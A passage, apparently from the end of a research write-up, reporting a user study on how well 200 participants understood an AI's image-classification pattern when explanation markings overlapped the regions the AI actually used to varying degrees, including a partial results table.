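| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The 200 participants did significantly worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Overlap can therefore affect how well people do when the marked region is known to be what the AI uses. The result doesn't extend to marks that only show what people consider relevant, and it may not hold for photographs, where people can see the objects themselves. Even with perfect overlap, only 14 of 51 participants could correctly describe the pattern the AI used.
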